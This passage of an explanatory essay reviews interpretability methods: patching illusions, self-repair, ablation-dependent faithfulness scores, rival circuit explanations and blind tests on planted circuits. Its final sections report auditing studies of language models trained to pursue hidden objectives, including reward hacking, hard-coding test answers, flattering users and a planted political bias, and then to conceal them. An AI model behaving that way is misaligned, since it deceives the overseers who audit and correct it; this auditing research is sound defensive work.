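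The researchers tried adding the "green" feature at one position after another in the carrot couplet, and it had an effect only at the line break. If the feature just made the word "green" more likely wherever it was added, adding it right before the last word should have worked at least as well. The earlier words of the line also changed. After a line about the moon's gentle light, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which builds up to the last word. Both results are hard to explain if the model looks for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

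The researchers also chose their labels and grouped their features before measuring the effects, which made it harder to fit their explanation to the results. They had expected the opposite result, though they reported this expectation only afterward.

The 70% figure is the share of lines that ended with the added word, whether or not they made sense. In one success, a poem about a bot named Claude continued with "who tried to be helpful and green". The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They don't know whether their tool missed the features in the other half or the model doesn't always plan.

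They also warn that some of their checks were bound to succeed. They held activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so any direct effects before that layer had to match the traced mechanism. They therefore gave the most weight to changes in what the model wrote. Those changes are good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes has a rhyme in place before it starts a line, and that the rhyme shapes the line. The changes do not show how often the model does this or how it chooses among candidate rhymes.

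### When the patch creates the effect

The rhyme experiments used features that someone had already found. Researchers can also have a program search for a direction that changes the output in the desired way when they patch only the activation's component along it. Such a search can succeed even if the network never uses the information in question.

Suppose a layer has two units. Every contract produces the activations (1, 0), and every news report produces (−1, 0). The later layers use only the second number, which is 0 on all real texts, so the difference between contracts and news reports never affects the output.

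To patch from activation a into activation b along a direction v of length 1, the researcher computes

patched = b + (a · v − b · v) v

The products a · v and b · v measure how far each activation extends along v. Take the diagonal direction, v = (1, 1)/√2, and patch from a contract into a news report. The contract extends 1/√2 along the diagonal and the report −1/√2, so the difference is √2, and

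patched = (−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, and the output changes, but no real text produces (0, 1). Patching along the diagonal transfers the difference between the texts from the first number, which the network ignores, to the second, which the network uses but which never varies in real text. The researcher could therefore mistake the diagonal for the direction that carries "this is a contract". The output stays the same if she patches along either axis alone. It also stays the same if she patches both numbers at once, because that gives (1, 0).

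Makelov and colleagues found this effect in GPT-2, using sentences that name two people and break off before the last word. In one, Mary and John go to a store, and the missing word is the name of the person John gives a bottle of milk to. The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues had earlier traced the circuit for this task. Some attention heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later "name mover" heads use the signal to copy the other name. A block of ordinary units in layer 8, between these two groups of heads, seemed to contribute almost nothing.

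Makelov's team searched that block for a direction that would make the model behave as if the two names had been swapped. They also searched the running list of numbers that every layer adds to, just after layer 8. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100% the preference is gone, and above 100% the model prefers the wrong name.

| What the team patched | Block of units in layer 8 | Running list after layer 8 |
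|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that should not matter | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations there | −8% | 123.6% |

In the block of units, most of the effect disappeared when the team removed the part of the direction that cannot reach later layers. Patching the whole block made the model slightly more confident in the right answer. We would expect both results if the patch had created a signal that the block does not normally carry. In the running list, all three patches had similar effects, and the direction closely matched the one the name mover heads are most sensitive to. The team concluded that this direction carries the position of the names.

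They also ran a control like those in the dead salmon paper, replacing the block's weights with random numbers and searching again. This search found a direction with an even stronger effect. A successful patch along a direction found by searching is therefore weak evidence that the block has learned anything about the task.

### Whether it is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, answered on behalf of the method, which several of them had helped develop. They object that the test for illusions rejects good explanations too. Makelov's team had illustrated the problem with a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units take the values x, 0 and x, and its output is

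0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

The third unit carries the signal, since patching it from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 raises the output from 1 to 5. When Wu and colleagues removed the part of the third unit's direction that cannot affect the output, patching raised the output only to 1.8, which is 20% of the original increase. By the proposed test, the third unit would therefore count as an illusion.

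This figure depends on whether the direction is rescaled after part of it is removed. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and Makelov's team scale directions back to length 1 before patching. Doing so here makes the output 5 again. But the misleading direction, a diagonal through the first and second units, also gives 5 after the same treatment. The output is a single number, so only one direction can affect it, and both directions reduce to that one. The test therefore can't distinguish a good direction from a misleading one in this network. Makelov and colleagues say that the distinction is artificial in this example, because rotating the coordinates swaps the two directions.

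Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Patches in blocks of units changed the model's answer at most 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov's team had argued that a circuit usually has several parts contributing to the same signal, so one part that shifts the preference by half is important, and three such parts together could change the answer.

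Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" because the network really does respond to the patch in this way, which they see as a fact about its geometry worth discovering. They are right, but the researcher wants to know what the network does when nobody is patching it. The most useful check for that, and the simplest in the table, is to compare patching along one direction with patching the whole part. If the first has a large effect and the second has none, she should not say that the part normally carries the information.

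### When other parts compensate

An intervention can also hide a real mechanism. When researchers ablate a name mover head in GPT-2, backup heads that normally do little start copying the name, an effect called self-repair. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which other parts of the model compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, if a researcher removes a head that normally adds 10 to the right answer's logit, she will see a drop of only about 3. She would notice the head but badly underestimate its contribution.

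She can't multiply by a correction factor, because the amount of self-repair varies from one input to another, as Hu and colleagues note. They also describe the opposite problem in songbirds. Briefly silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's singing at once, but the bird recovers if the region is permanently destroyed. Sudden silencing also upsets other regions that depend on input from the silenced one, which makes that region look more essential than it is.

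Even a correct measurement of how much a part matters does not show what the part does. Suppose that ablating the "legal language" unit makes the model worse at predicting contracts. The unit might recognize legal subject matter, track the numbering of clauses, or amplify a signal that another part computes. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching to distinguish some of these possibilities. The researcher changes the output of part A as a later part B receives it, but leaves it unchanged for every other part. She can then tell whether A affects the answer through B, or affects it directly while B only adjusts the strength. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue more generally that an effect identifies a mechanism only under certain assumptions, such as that the patch has not activated another pathway.

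### A score that depends on the ablation

Researchers often test a whole circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the model's performance remains. They call the result a faithfulness score. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit for choosing between two names kept 87% of the full model's preference for the right name.

Miller and colleagues retested the same circuit with small changes to the method. They ablated connections instead of whole parts, used activations from other sentences instead of averages, or ablated at every word instead of only the positions outside the circuit. Depending on these choices, the score could exceed 100% or fall below 0%. Wang's team had described their circuit as a set of connections at particular words. The version of the test closest to that description gave a median score well over 100%, which means the ablated model preferred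 the right name more strongly than the full model did.

The circuit matched the model well on average but poorly on many individual sentences, and on a few the score reached tens of thousands of percent. An explanation can score well on average because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

Miller and colleagues think the right ablation method depends on the question being asked, so two methods can produce different circuits that are both correct. They show this with a tiny network that was written by hand, so its workings were known. For each character in a text, the network outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every text. If researchers replace that connection's activation with one from another text, nothing changes, so they will leave the connection out of the circuit. If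 they set the activation to zero, the network loses the position and fails, so they will include the connection.

Researchers can choose which ablation to use, and they could easily do so after seeing the scores. Miller's team compared seven earlier studies, and no two had used the same method. A score of 87% means little unless the researchers chose the ablation for a stated reason, preferably before they ran the others.

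### Locating an error without being able to correct it

To support a claim about where in a network a behaviour comes from, researchers sometimes show that they can change the behaviour by intervening there. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) tested how closely locating a behaviour is linked to being able to change it. They studied sign errors, in which a language model swaps a plus and a minus but does everything else correctly. One model gave the determinant of a matrix as 323 instead of 83 because of a single wrong sign.

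Researchers gave five open models problems on determinants and integration by parts. They replayed each model's own solution up to the sign in question and measured how strongly each layer's activations favoured the sign the model wrote. For 70% to 100% of the errors, depending on the model and task, this preference peaked in the last quarter of the layers. The researchers then identified a direction associated with writing a minus sign and subtracted it at the layers that contributed most.

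They used 1,000 cases to choose the layers, the direction and the pass marks, recorded their predictions, and then tested 2,253 new cases. The table combines both sets of cases for the determinants.

| Model | Errors peaking in the last quarter of layers | Minus signs flipped in wrong solutions | Minus signs flipped in correct solutions | Plus signs flipped in correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
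| Gemma | 72% | 39% | 59% | 10% |
| Qwen | 80% | 28% | 42% | 0% |
| Llama | 94% | 35% | 95% | 0% |
| Mistral | 95% | 34% | 63% | 79% |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 3% | 1% | 4% |

Phi-4's errors were the most consistent in peaking late, and steering hardly affected them. On the new cases across both tasks, steering flipped between 4% and 93% of the minus signs in wrong solutions. Subtracting a random direction of the same size flipped only 1 of 923, so the effects in the other models did not come from disturbing the network in general. Of the 29 registered predictions that the team could score, 23 passed, including the one that steering would fail on Phi-4.

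The team also steered correct solutions. In Llama, the same subtraction flipped 95% of the minus signs in those solutions and none of the plus signs, so the direction represents "minus", whether or not a minus is right. If the team had looked only at wrong solutions, they might have concluded that the direction represented sign errors.

The study also shows why a researcher should ablate parts together as well as one at a time. Removing the direction from a single layer usually had almost no effect, but removing it from five layers together lowered Llama's preference for the wrong sign by 4.25 logits on determinants and 7.09 on integration. In Phi-4, about 15 late layers contributed to the sign. Its preference on determinants was typically 17.8 logits, and ablating the 15 most important layers lowered that preference by only 1.34.

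The title's claim is right, but the paper uses "localization" loosely. The last quarter of a network may contain 10 or 20 layers, and Phi-4's mechanism was spread across most of them. Phi-4 was the "best-localized" model in the sense that its errors peaked late, not that the team had narrowed them down to a few parts. The result would be more surprising if a model had resisted steering at a single, clearly identified layer.

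Agarwal and colleagues suggest that models respond to steering when certain layers push toward a minus sign whatever the right answer is. They think models resist steering when those layers instead amplify whichever sign the model already favours. But steering flipped 21 of the 26 minus signs in Llama's wrong solutions on integration, even though they classify Llama as a pure amplifier. The size of Phi-4's preference and the number of layers involved seem to explain its resistance better. Both explanations still need to be tested on models other than the ones they were based on.

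### Making an intervention a severe test

A severe test is one that a false explanation would probably fail. Many interventions are not severe tests, because damaging a network in almost any way will make it worse at something. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers first state what operation a part of the network performs, then predict where and when an effect should appear, which later quantities should change and in what direction, and which should stay about the same.

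For the "legal language" unit, the researcher could predict that replacing its activation with one from a news report will make the model worse at predicting legal terms in court judgments. She should say how much worse, allowing for self-repair, and in which later layers the effect should first appear. She should also predict that the model will do no worse on board game rulebooks, and that replacing the activations of other units that fire equally often will affect its predictions on the judgments much less.

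The prediction about rulebooks is the most useful for choosing between her labels. If the unit tracks numbered clauses, the model should get worse on rulebooks and stay about the same on judgments without numbering. If it gets worse on both, she will have shown that the unit matters, but neither label will adequately describe what it does.

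## When several explanations fit the same network

The researcher can test "legal language" against "numbered clauses" because the two labels imply different results on rulebooks. But two explanations can imply the same results on every test she has run, or even on every test she could run with the access she has. An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence rules out every other candidate.

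### Two procedures and two circuits

Suppose a small network controls a staircase light with two switches. The light should be on when exactly one switch is up, a rule that logicians call XOR. The network could follow either of two procedures:

- Procedure A checks whether at least one switch is up and whether they are not both up. It turns the light on if both checks succeed.
- Procedure B checks whether only the first switch is up and whether only the second is up. It turns the light on if either check succeeds.

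| Switches up | A: at least one up | A: not both up | B: only first up | B: only second up | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | yes | no | no | off |
| First | yes | yes | yes | no | on |
| Second | yes | yes | no | yes | on |
| Both | yes | no | no | no | off |

The light behaves the same way under both procedures, so flipping switches can't distinguish them, but activation patching can. The researcher runs the network with both switches up and sets the first check to the value it has when only the first switch is up. Under procedure A, that check succeeds in both cases, so the light stays off. Under procedure B, the check changes from "no" to "yes" and the light comes on.

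To do this, she has to know which units carry the first check. If she tries many groups of units, she may find one group that responds as procedure A implies and another that responds as procedure B implies.

The circuit can be ambiguous too. Suppose units P and Q both signal that exactly one switch is up, and either signal is enough to turn the light on. The circuits through P and Q each reproduce the network's behaviour on their own.

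### Too little evidence, or a real duplicate

When two explanations fit the same network, the researcher may have too little evidence to tell them apart, or the network may contain two parts that do the same job. The two cases need different tests.

| | Too little evidence | Real redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| What is true | At least one explanation is wrong | Both parts do the job |
| What to do | Find an input or a patch for which the explanations imply different results | Remove each part alone, then both together |
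| What she should see | One explanation fails | Little changes until both parts are gone |

Because of self-repair, she should also check whether Q already carried the signal before she removed P.

Circuits in language models show signs of both problems. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that a search can return a substantially different circuit when its examples are replaced with others that have the same meaning, which would be a reason to repeat the search on new examples before believing any one circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally different but interchangeable circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, so it would be wrong to read each circuit as a separate mechanism. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took groups of neurons that researchers would report as an explanation and tested every subset of each group. Alternatives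 were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

The size of a circuit's parts also matters. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole attention heads and blocks were consistent, but unrelated tasks shared largely the same circuits. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but not consistent.

### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

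Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. They tried the two usual ways of explaining one that had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR perfectly.

The first approach is to find a circuit and then interpret it. The team ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that computed XOR without error. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. They found about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit on average, or 45,543 in all.

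In the second approach, researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. They pick units to stand for each step, patch them, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm implies. The team tested only two algorithms this way, and both passed perfectly, with a total of 159 ways to match them to the network.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first method. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one algorithm-first explanation, and none had exactly one circuit-first explanation.

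These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection. The full network also may not rely on a circuit that works when everything else is deleted. And XOR has only four cases, so matching its behavior is a weak test of an explanation. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, though the decline levelled off after four gates. The team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone, but those layers were tiny too. The study shows that thousands of incompatible explanations can meet the standard criteria, but it does not establish how many would in a large language model.

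### A mapping that fits almost any algorithm

The algorithm-first method applies causal abstraction. On this view, a network implements an algorithm if its activations can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that changing the activations has the same effect as changing the corresponding variables. The definition doesn't require the mapping to be linear, but researchers usually allow only linear mappings, which match each variable to fixed directions in the activations.

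Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the mapping can be as complicated as one likes, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs it. The proof needs five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
2. Every layer keeps all the information about the input.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
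4. The algorithm's steps can be matched to the network's layers in order.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third conditions explain why the result holds. A layer still contains the whole input, so the mapping can compute the algorithm's intermediate value from it. For any desired output, some activations will produce it, so the mapping can then select activations that give the answer the algorithm requires. The network therefore appears to implement the algorithm, even though the mapping does the computation.

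The team then trained flexible mappings on real networks, using the two-name task from the GPT-2 patching experiments. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. It fitted Pythia models of every size they tried, including two that never learned the task. It also scored 100% on models with random weights. These models fail the theorem's fifth condition, so the problem occurs in practice even where the theorem doesn't apply.

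One mapping scored low on names it had not been trained on. In a separate experiment with a small network, one of three algorithms never scored above about 50%, probably because the mapping was still not flexible enough. Linear mappings followed the real model more closely, fitting well only once the model had learned the task, although they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy.

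Sutter and colleagues recommend linear mappings when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how complicated a mapping may be. Researchers can at least repeat the analysis on a random network and on unfamiliar names, since a mapping that computes the answer itself instead of reading it from the network is likely to fail one of these tests.

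### Three explanations of the same shuffling network

Separate research teams have also proposed rival explanations. The best-documented case concerns small networks that learned to combine shuffles of five items. The network receives two of the 120 possible shuffles and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Mathematicians call the set of shuffles a group and combining them group multiplication.

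In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) explained the networks using representation theory. The theory represents each shuffle as a matrix, a square grid of numbers, and multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. The paper proposed that the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer by comparing it with the product, with the right answer scoring highest.

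Their evidence looked very strong. The scores from two kinds of matrix explained 84.8% of the variation in one network's 120 outputs, and its input weights consisted almost entirely of entries from those matrices. Removing the main matrix product from the hidden units raised the loss from 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than guessing. Removing the parts that the explanation treats as noise did no harm. But they did not work out in general how the hidden units multiplied matrices, and they could not explain why networks learned one kind of four-by-four matrix, called the standard representation, more often than another of the same size.

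Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case of one-by-one matrices. They found instead that most hidden units responded alike to all the shuffles in certain sets, called cosets, such as the set of all shuffles that move item 1 to position 5.

Units can detect whether a combined shuffle belongs to one of these sets by subtraction. Suppose a unit assigns the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five positions. The first shuffle moves item 1 to some position, and the second shuffle moves the item in some position to position 5. If those two positions are the same, item 1 ends up in position 5. The unit subtracts one position's number from the other's, so the result is zero only when the positions match. Units turn negative results into zero, so a single unit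 misses half of the mismatches, but a second unit that subtracts in the opposite order detects the rest. When either unit fires, it counts against every answer that puts item 1 in position 5. Other units do the same for other items and positions.

The two explanations predict very similar outputs. For the standard representation, the matrix score of an answer is the number of items it puts in the right place, minus one. A network that counted matching positions would rank the answers the same way. The match Chughtai's team found between outputs and scores is therefore not evidence for one explanation over the other.

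Stander and colleagues also intervened on the network. They correctly predicted that flipping the sign of one input's contribution would ruin it, that flipping both would do no harm, and that letting units respond to negative results as well as positive ones would improve it. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, later repeated the interventions on networks that add numbers on a clock face with 53 hours. The coset explanation cannot apply to these networks, because 53 is prime and the group has no smaller groups inside it from which to form useful sets. The interventions still had the same kinds of effect, so they were not a severe test of the coset explanation.

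Wu and colleagues found structure that both earlier teams missed. In the simplest case, all the units use the same five numbers for the positions, and each of the 25 combinations of item and final position has its own unit. Every wrong answer then has at least one unit counting against it, and the right answer has none. This explains why the weights look like matrix entries and why the units respond to cosets. It also explains the preference that puzzled Chughtai's team, because a complete circuit needs at least 25 units for the standard representation and at least 100 for the other representation.

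To test how complete each explanation was, they turned it into a proof about the network's accuracy. A program builds an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates the margin by which it scores each right answer above the wrong ones. The program then calculates the maximum amount by which the real network's outputs could differ from the ideal network's. Wherever the margin is larger than this maximum difference, the real network must also be right. If the explanation leaves out something important, the maximum difference is large and the program can guarantee very little.

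| Explanation | What it got right | What it left out | Guaranteed accuracy in 100 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrices | The outputs and the content of the weights | How the units multiply | No useful guarantee |
| Cosets | Which shuffles each unit treats alike | How the units' numbers fit together | 0% in every network |
| Unified | Both of these, and how the units combine | Why about half of the networks differ | At least 95% in 45 networks |

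The proofs took about a third as long as trying all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. They are strong evidence for the unified explanation in the networks where they succeed. A guarantee of 0% is weaker evidence against an explanation, because the program may have been too pessimistic, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. But in many of the networks where their own proof failed, they found on inspection that the units did not share the same numbers or that some combinations were missing. So they do not claim to understand those networks.

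Both earlier teams described individual units correctly but claimed more about what the whole network did than their evidence supported.

### What it costs to settle a claim

Researchers would like to know in advance whether an experiment can settle such a question. *The price of knowing how a network computes*, from November 2026, gives a formula for this. A certificate is a procedure that keeps testing until it can assert a claim with at most a chance α of being wrong. The average number of interventions it needs is at least

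log(1/α) / D*

Here log is the natural logarithm, and D* is the average information each intervention provides for distinguishing the real network from the most similar network in which the claim is false. If D* is zero, no amount of data of that kind will settle the claim, as with the staircase light when the researcher may only flip switches. She needs a different kind of experiment, such as a patch, to make D* larger than zero.

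Suppose she claims that a certain set of attention heads carries a model's answer more than 90% of the time. In each trial, she patches the heads from another prompt and checks whether the model switches to that prompt's answer. With α at 5%, the formula gives these minimum costs:

| True success rate | Interventions needed, on average |
|---|---|
| 95% | about 180 |
| 92% | about 1,260 |
| 91% | about 5,230 |

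Halving the distance between a success rate and the threshold roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed to tell them apart. Researchers often ignore this. When they estimated success rates from 100 prompts in GPT-2-sized models, they accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time.

The team registered claims about seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters and predicted how much work each claim would take to certify. They certified 220 of the 223 claims they tested, and the work fell within the predicted range 89% of the time. The amount of work depended heavily on how a claim was worded. A single example can certify that some set of heads of a given size is enough, but certifying that no smaller set is enough requires ruling out every smaller set. That took about 1,000 interventions for all the single heads in a model and 100,000 to 300,000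 for all the pairs.

Certificates do not make an explanation unique. Even if two heads are enough, another pair may be enough too, and the certificate does not show what either pair computes. An explanation that is right for one network may also be wrong for similar ones. For example, only some of Dhawan's fly networks needed the cells T4 and T5. The team examined ten training runs of a Pythia model that differed only in their random seed. All ten were at least 91% accurate at choosing between two names, but they needed different numbers of heads. Two runs needed one head, four needed two, and three needed three. In the remaining run, the smallest sufficient set found had five.

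### Whether one explanation is the goal

Méloux and colleagues describe two ways to respond when several explanations fit the same network. Researchers can accept more than one, provided that each serves a stated purpose, such as predicting or controlling the network, or they can tighten the criteria so that fewer pass. Méloux and colleagues found in their experiments that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected for having one extra unit. They suggest requiring an explanation either to account for all of the network's states and justify whatever it leaves out, or to pass several different kinds of test.

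The case for seeking one true explanation is that a network carries out one particular calculation, however people describe it. Explanations that agree on every test so far may disagree on an untested input. Someone auditing a model for a hidden mechanism is worried about those inputs, so an explanation that only matches past tests is not enough.

However, scientists often work with more than one account of the same phenomenon. Physicists can describe a planet's motion with either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities but give identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues also consider that reaching a unique explanation may require unrealistically strong assumptions.

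The physics example supports accepting rival explanations that make the same predictions about everything one could observe. Few rival explanations in interpretability do. The matrix and coset explanations, for example, described what the hidden units do differently, so accepting both would have left open a question that could be answered.

Real redundancy is different because the rival explanations are then parts of one larger explanation. A researcher is right to say that the circuit through P is enough to work the staircase light. If she says it is the only mechanism, she will expect the light to fail when she removes P, but Q will keep it on.

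## Blind tests on models whose workings are known

We know that P and Q both work the staircase light only because we made the network up. Researchers can do something similar with real networks. One person builds a network around a mechanism she chooses. Investigators who don't know the mechanism study the network and commit to an explanation before they see the answer, so hindsight can't influence their explanation. They then compare it with the mechanism she built in.

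A colleague could test the researcher's method of labelling units by training two models, one with a unit that responds to legal subject matter and one with a unit that responds to numbered clauses, and giving her both without saying which is which. If she reads the twenty texts that activate each unit most and labels both units "legal language", her method doesn't distinguish between them, however obvious the labels felt.

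### Neuroscience on a microchip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, the processor in early home computers such as the Apple I. Engineers understand this chip completely. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers. Jonas and Kording used a simulation that tracked the state of all 3,510 transistors while the chip started up one of three video games, and they treated the transistors as neurons and the games as behaviours.

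| Analysis | What it reported | How the chip works |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one transistor at a time | Some transistors are necessary for one game only | Transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that are not specific to any game |
| Compare each transistor's switching with the screen | A few respond strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | The ones examined have no direct role in brightness |
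| Average the activity in each region | Regions have their own rhythms | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Predict one region's activity from another's past | In one game, the accumulator, which holds results, does not affect the registers | It does affect them |
| Reduce all activity to six patterns | Some patterns follow the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real but reveal little about how the chip computes |

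Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, removing any one of 1,565 others had no effect, and removing any one of the rest stopped one or two games. A researcher who didn't know the chip could have measured these effects correctly and still announced a "Donkey Kong transistor", wrongly assuming that a part necessary for only one game must be specialized for it. Jonas and Kording think the removals would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation, since a game involves many operations at once.

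The study was not blind. Jonas and Kording knew how the chip worked and judged the results themselves, so the failures may look more obvious to them, and to us, than they would have to someone with only the data. They also describe what they tested as the "naïve use" of these methods. Still, the analyses had complete, noiseless data on a fairly simple machine, and it is hard to see why they would do better on a brain.

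### Planting a circuit

The simplest way to know a network's mechanism is to write it oneself. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns human-readable code into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The compiled network runs exactly that code, but it looks quite unlike a trained one because most of its weights and activations are zero and it has no superposition. An interpretability method could therefore do well on a compiled network and then fail on a real model.

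Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore used training to plant circuits. Their procedure works roughly as follows:

1. Assign each step of a known program to a part of a new network, such as an attention head.
2. Run the program and the network on one input, but give one step, and the part assigned to it, the values they have on another input.
3. Penalize the network if its output differs from the program's.
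4. Do the same swap on a part that has no assigned step, and penalize the network if its output changes.

Without the last step, unassigned parts could contribute to the computation, as Gupta and colleagues found in networks they trained without it. They have released 86 networks with planted circuits, including one for a simplified version of the two-name task from GPT-2. The spread of their weights is much closer to that of ordinary trained networks than to that of compiled ones.

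They scored each method for finding circuits by how well it separated the planted connections from the others. Suppose a network has 100 connections, of which 10 belong to the planted circuit. With a strict threshold, the method might keep 8 connections, 7 of them planted, which means it found 70% of the circuit and wrongly included about 1% of the other connections. With a loose threshold, it might keep 30, including all 10 planted ones but also 22% of the others. Plotting the percentage of the circuit found against the percentage of other connections wrongly included, for every threshold, gives a curve, and the score is the area under it. A method that ranks every planted connection above all the others scores 1, and random ranking scores about 0.5.

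Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on 16 networks. ACDC, which intervenes on connections to see which ones matter, did clearly better than subnetwork probing, which uses gradients to learn which parts it can leave out. A randomly chosen ACDC score would be higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time. Earlier comparisons, which relied on circuits that people had found by hand, had not shown a clear difference.

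But part of this gap may come from how the circuits were planted. The networks had unusually small gradients, possibly because training continued until they matched the program perfectly, and small gradients would put gradient methods at a disadvantage. The team also found that some parts outside the planted circuit mattered when they set activations to zero instead of swapping them. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean that the circuits are "not entirely true", though it also fits the common view that zero is an unreliable replacement.

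Reference circuits can also test the faithfulness scores that researchers use when they don't know the true circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size that the same method found for the same task. The circuit with the better faithfulness score sometimes behaved worse on held-out examples.

These benchmarks mostly check whether a method finds the right parts, and *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* notes that few check explanations of what the parts do. Its own agent, HYVE, had to explain parts of compiled networks, so its explanations could be checked against the original program. An agent's explanation can also be compared with one that experts have published, but Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* that experts' explanations can be incomplete.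 They add that a language model may reproduce these explanations by informed guessing, or from memory, in which case the test isn't blind.

### A model with a hidden objective

In an auditing game, one team plants a behaviour in a language model and another tries to find out what it is. In a game published in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and then trained it not to reveal it. The objective was a kind of reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

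This is better evidence than any number of explanations written afterward, because the teams could have failed, and one did. But four teams are too few to show which tools determined whether a team succeeded, and no one who has learned the answer can play the game again.

Researchers can run a game repeatedly with AI agents, because each copy starts without knowing the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports how such agents did on the same hidden objective. They could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search its training data by meaning. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time and tended to get stuck on an early hypothesis. To avoid this, Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and the training data search were "key to winning", so these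 successes don't show what an auditor could learn from the model's internals alone. An outside auditor often wouldn't have the training data.

In one transcript, an interpretability tool led an agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often. The agent tested this in ordinary conversation by asking for travel advice about Switzerland, and the model suggested packing bottled water. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, which may have made them better at it than they would be at others.

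### What interpretability tools add

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test from 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and further training had made it less likely to admit to the behaviour. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

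| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a program that supplies the opening words of many replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, and a program that makes the model write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, and a program that makes the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

None of these programs examines the model's internals. Interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on some models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tools hardly changed the rate on comparable models that had learned from examples of the behaviour, and they made the agent slightly worse on models trained more strongly not to confess.

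A tool that clearly helped wasn't always necessary. The agent discovered one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 with the program that supplied opening words.

Some failures were the agents' fault. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the test answers. The autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code, so a better investigator might have learned more from the same features.

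In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) separated what a tool contributes from what a model's words reveal. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. A model might decide whether to buy a car using between one and four of the ten facts it received. They trained some models to state the real rule, some to state a false one, and some to give no explanation. An AI auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others. The table shows the percentage it got right.

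| Extra information for the auditor | Model gives no explanation | Model states the real rule | Model states a false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| What the model wrote when prompted to explain | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| A traced circuit | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |

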